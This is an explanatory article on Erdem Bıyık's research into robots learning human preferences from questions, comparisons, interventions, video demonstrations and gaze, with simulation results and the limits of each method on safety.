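The robot asks its most valuable question if the value exceeds a set threshold, and otherwise carries on. (The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum before averaging over *w*, which would make every question worth exactly zero, but the accompanying text describes the version above.)

Suppose a car comes up behind a slower one. Overtaking is worth 4 to a passenger in a hurry and −6 to a nervous one, slowing down is worth 0 to both, and the car assigns equal probability to the two kinds of passenger. Without asking, it should slow down, because overtaking is worth −1 on average. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it will overtake half the time and gain 4 when it does, so the question is worth 2 on average. On an empty road where both passengers would want the same action, the question is worth nothing, even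 though the answer could still have high mutual information with the passenger's tastes.

Myers and colleagues tested the method with 22 people in an online driving simulation. They compared it with asking at random and with asking when the car was uncertain about the value of its best action. The car's average speed differed from people's preferred speed by 7.9 percent with the new method, 11.3 percent with random questions and 14.7 percent with the uncertainty rule. The new method also asked fewer questions, and people agreed more strongly that it asked at important moments (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.2 and 4.0 for the other two).

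The method assumes that people can answer immediately, which may be unrealistic in city traffic. It also requires them to compare single actions, which is harder for small robot arm movements than for lane changes. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (2025), an overview of his research, Bıyık adds that such answers carry little information.

He also proposes learning from interventions, in which a person takes control because they expect the robot to make a mistake. His method, MILE, assumes that people compare what they would do with what they think the robot is about to do, and step in if the difference in value outweighs the effort of intervening. This lets the robot learn from the times when a person could have intervened but didn't, since its behaviour was then probably acceptable.

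Interventions require the person to have the skill to control the robot, if only briefly, which brings back part of the problem that comparisons avoid. MILE accounts for people misjudging what the robot will do but, as Bıyık describes it, not for mistaken beliefs about the world, which Shaheen and colleagues found can affect decisions to switch a robot off.

Safety remains largely open. One method in the thesis marks out a region of trajectories for the robot to avoid, but only as a soft constraint. Bıyık says his methods can't be used in safety-critical systems because they lack hard constraints. Robots could first use existing techniques for safe exploration to decide which trajectories to show, but someone would have to define safety precisely, so he suggests learning what is safe from comparisons too. Robometer does not fill this gap, because Liang and colleagues left training it to recognise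 safety-critical states for future work.

### How Bıyık's view has changed

In 2023 Bıyık and Sadigh contributed to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 32-author paper led by Stephen Casper and Xander Davies. Papers from Bıyık's group have since cited it. Hirota and colleagues cite it for two weaknesses of comparisons, that human data is unreliable and that each answer gives little information. Zhou and Bıyık cite it when they call differences between people's preferences a critical open problem.

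Bıyık is more critical of comparisons in his 2025 overview than in the thesis. He still values them because they are easy to give, but writes that they can require too many rounds of interaction to be practical for ordinary users. He also calls them unnatural, since people usually teach each other by talking or by doing the task themselves.

The thesis mostly starts with a robot that knows the features of a task and has to learn their weights, but in the later overview, the robot arrives with general skills learned from large datasets and its owner adapts it to a particular home or job. This usually takes hundreds of expert demonstrations for each new task, which Bıyık wants to replace with feedback that anyone can give.

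One of his examples is HAND, which learns from a video of a person doing the task by hand. The robot traces the hand's path, searches its stored recordings for similar movements in similar settings, and trains on them. In tests, a physical robot arm learned long tasks in under four minutes from a single video. HAND lets people teach a robot without the difficulty of controlling it, but it offers little to exoskeleton users with paralysis, for whom the case for comparisons remains strongest.

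Bıyık's group has also begun to use signals people give without trying. Their algorithms track where a person looks to identify which parts of a scene matter, and he reports that this makes learning from demonstrations over 25 percent more data-efficient. He suggests that gestures, facial expressions and tone of voice could also be used, much as he did at the end of the thesis.

In late 2026, LiraLab, his laboratory at the University of Southern California, still described his larger programme in the same two parts, adding that a robot's adaptation to others should be "beneficial and sustainable". Most of the later work above is still about learning what people want. The car that asks questions as it drives goes a little further by adapting to its passenger during the journey, but it does not try to influence other drivers.
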